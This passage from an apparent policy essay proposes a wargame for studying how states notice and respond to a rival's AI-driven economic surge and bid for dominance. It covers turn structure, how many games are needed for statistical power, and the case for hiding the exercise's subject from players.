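Three-month turns would suit the subject, with statistics arriving a turn late and sometimes being revised. After each turn, every member of the follower's team would privately estimate the likelihood of a surge and of a bid for dominance, and write down what the team should do. The organisers could then measure the detection lag and the response lag separately, and see whether players doubted the evidence or believed it but chose to wait. Other teams could play ASML's home country, whose cooperation a follower would need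 for any embargo, and a nuclear-armed state with no AI industry.

Such a game would need far more runs than most games get. Suppose followers attack in 30% of games when they have little information and in 10% when they have plenty. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 60 games of each kind. The same 120 games could test all four rows of the table, because each game counts towards every comparison. With 13 players and two hours a game, that would be about 3,100 player hours, a little over twice what Girven reported for RAND. A realistic version would take longer than two hours, since the follower's team needs time to argue.

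The organisers would also have to hide the subject from the players, because anyone invited to a game about an AI growth surge would spot the surge in the first turn. They would do better to invite players to a general exercise on relations between the great powers, with elections, a banking crisis and a border dispute also demanding their attention, and to include the steel and electricity figures among the other papers.
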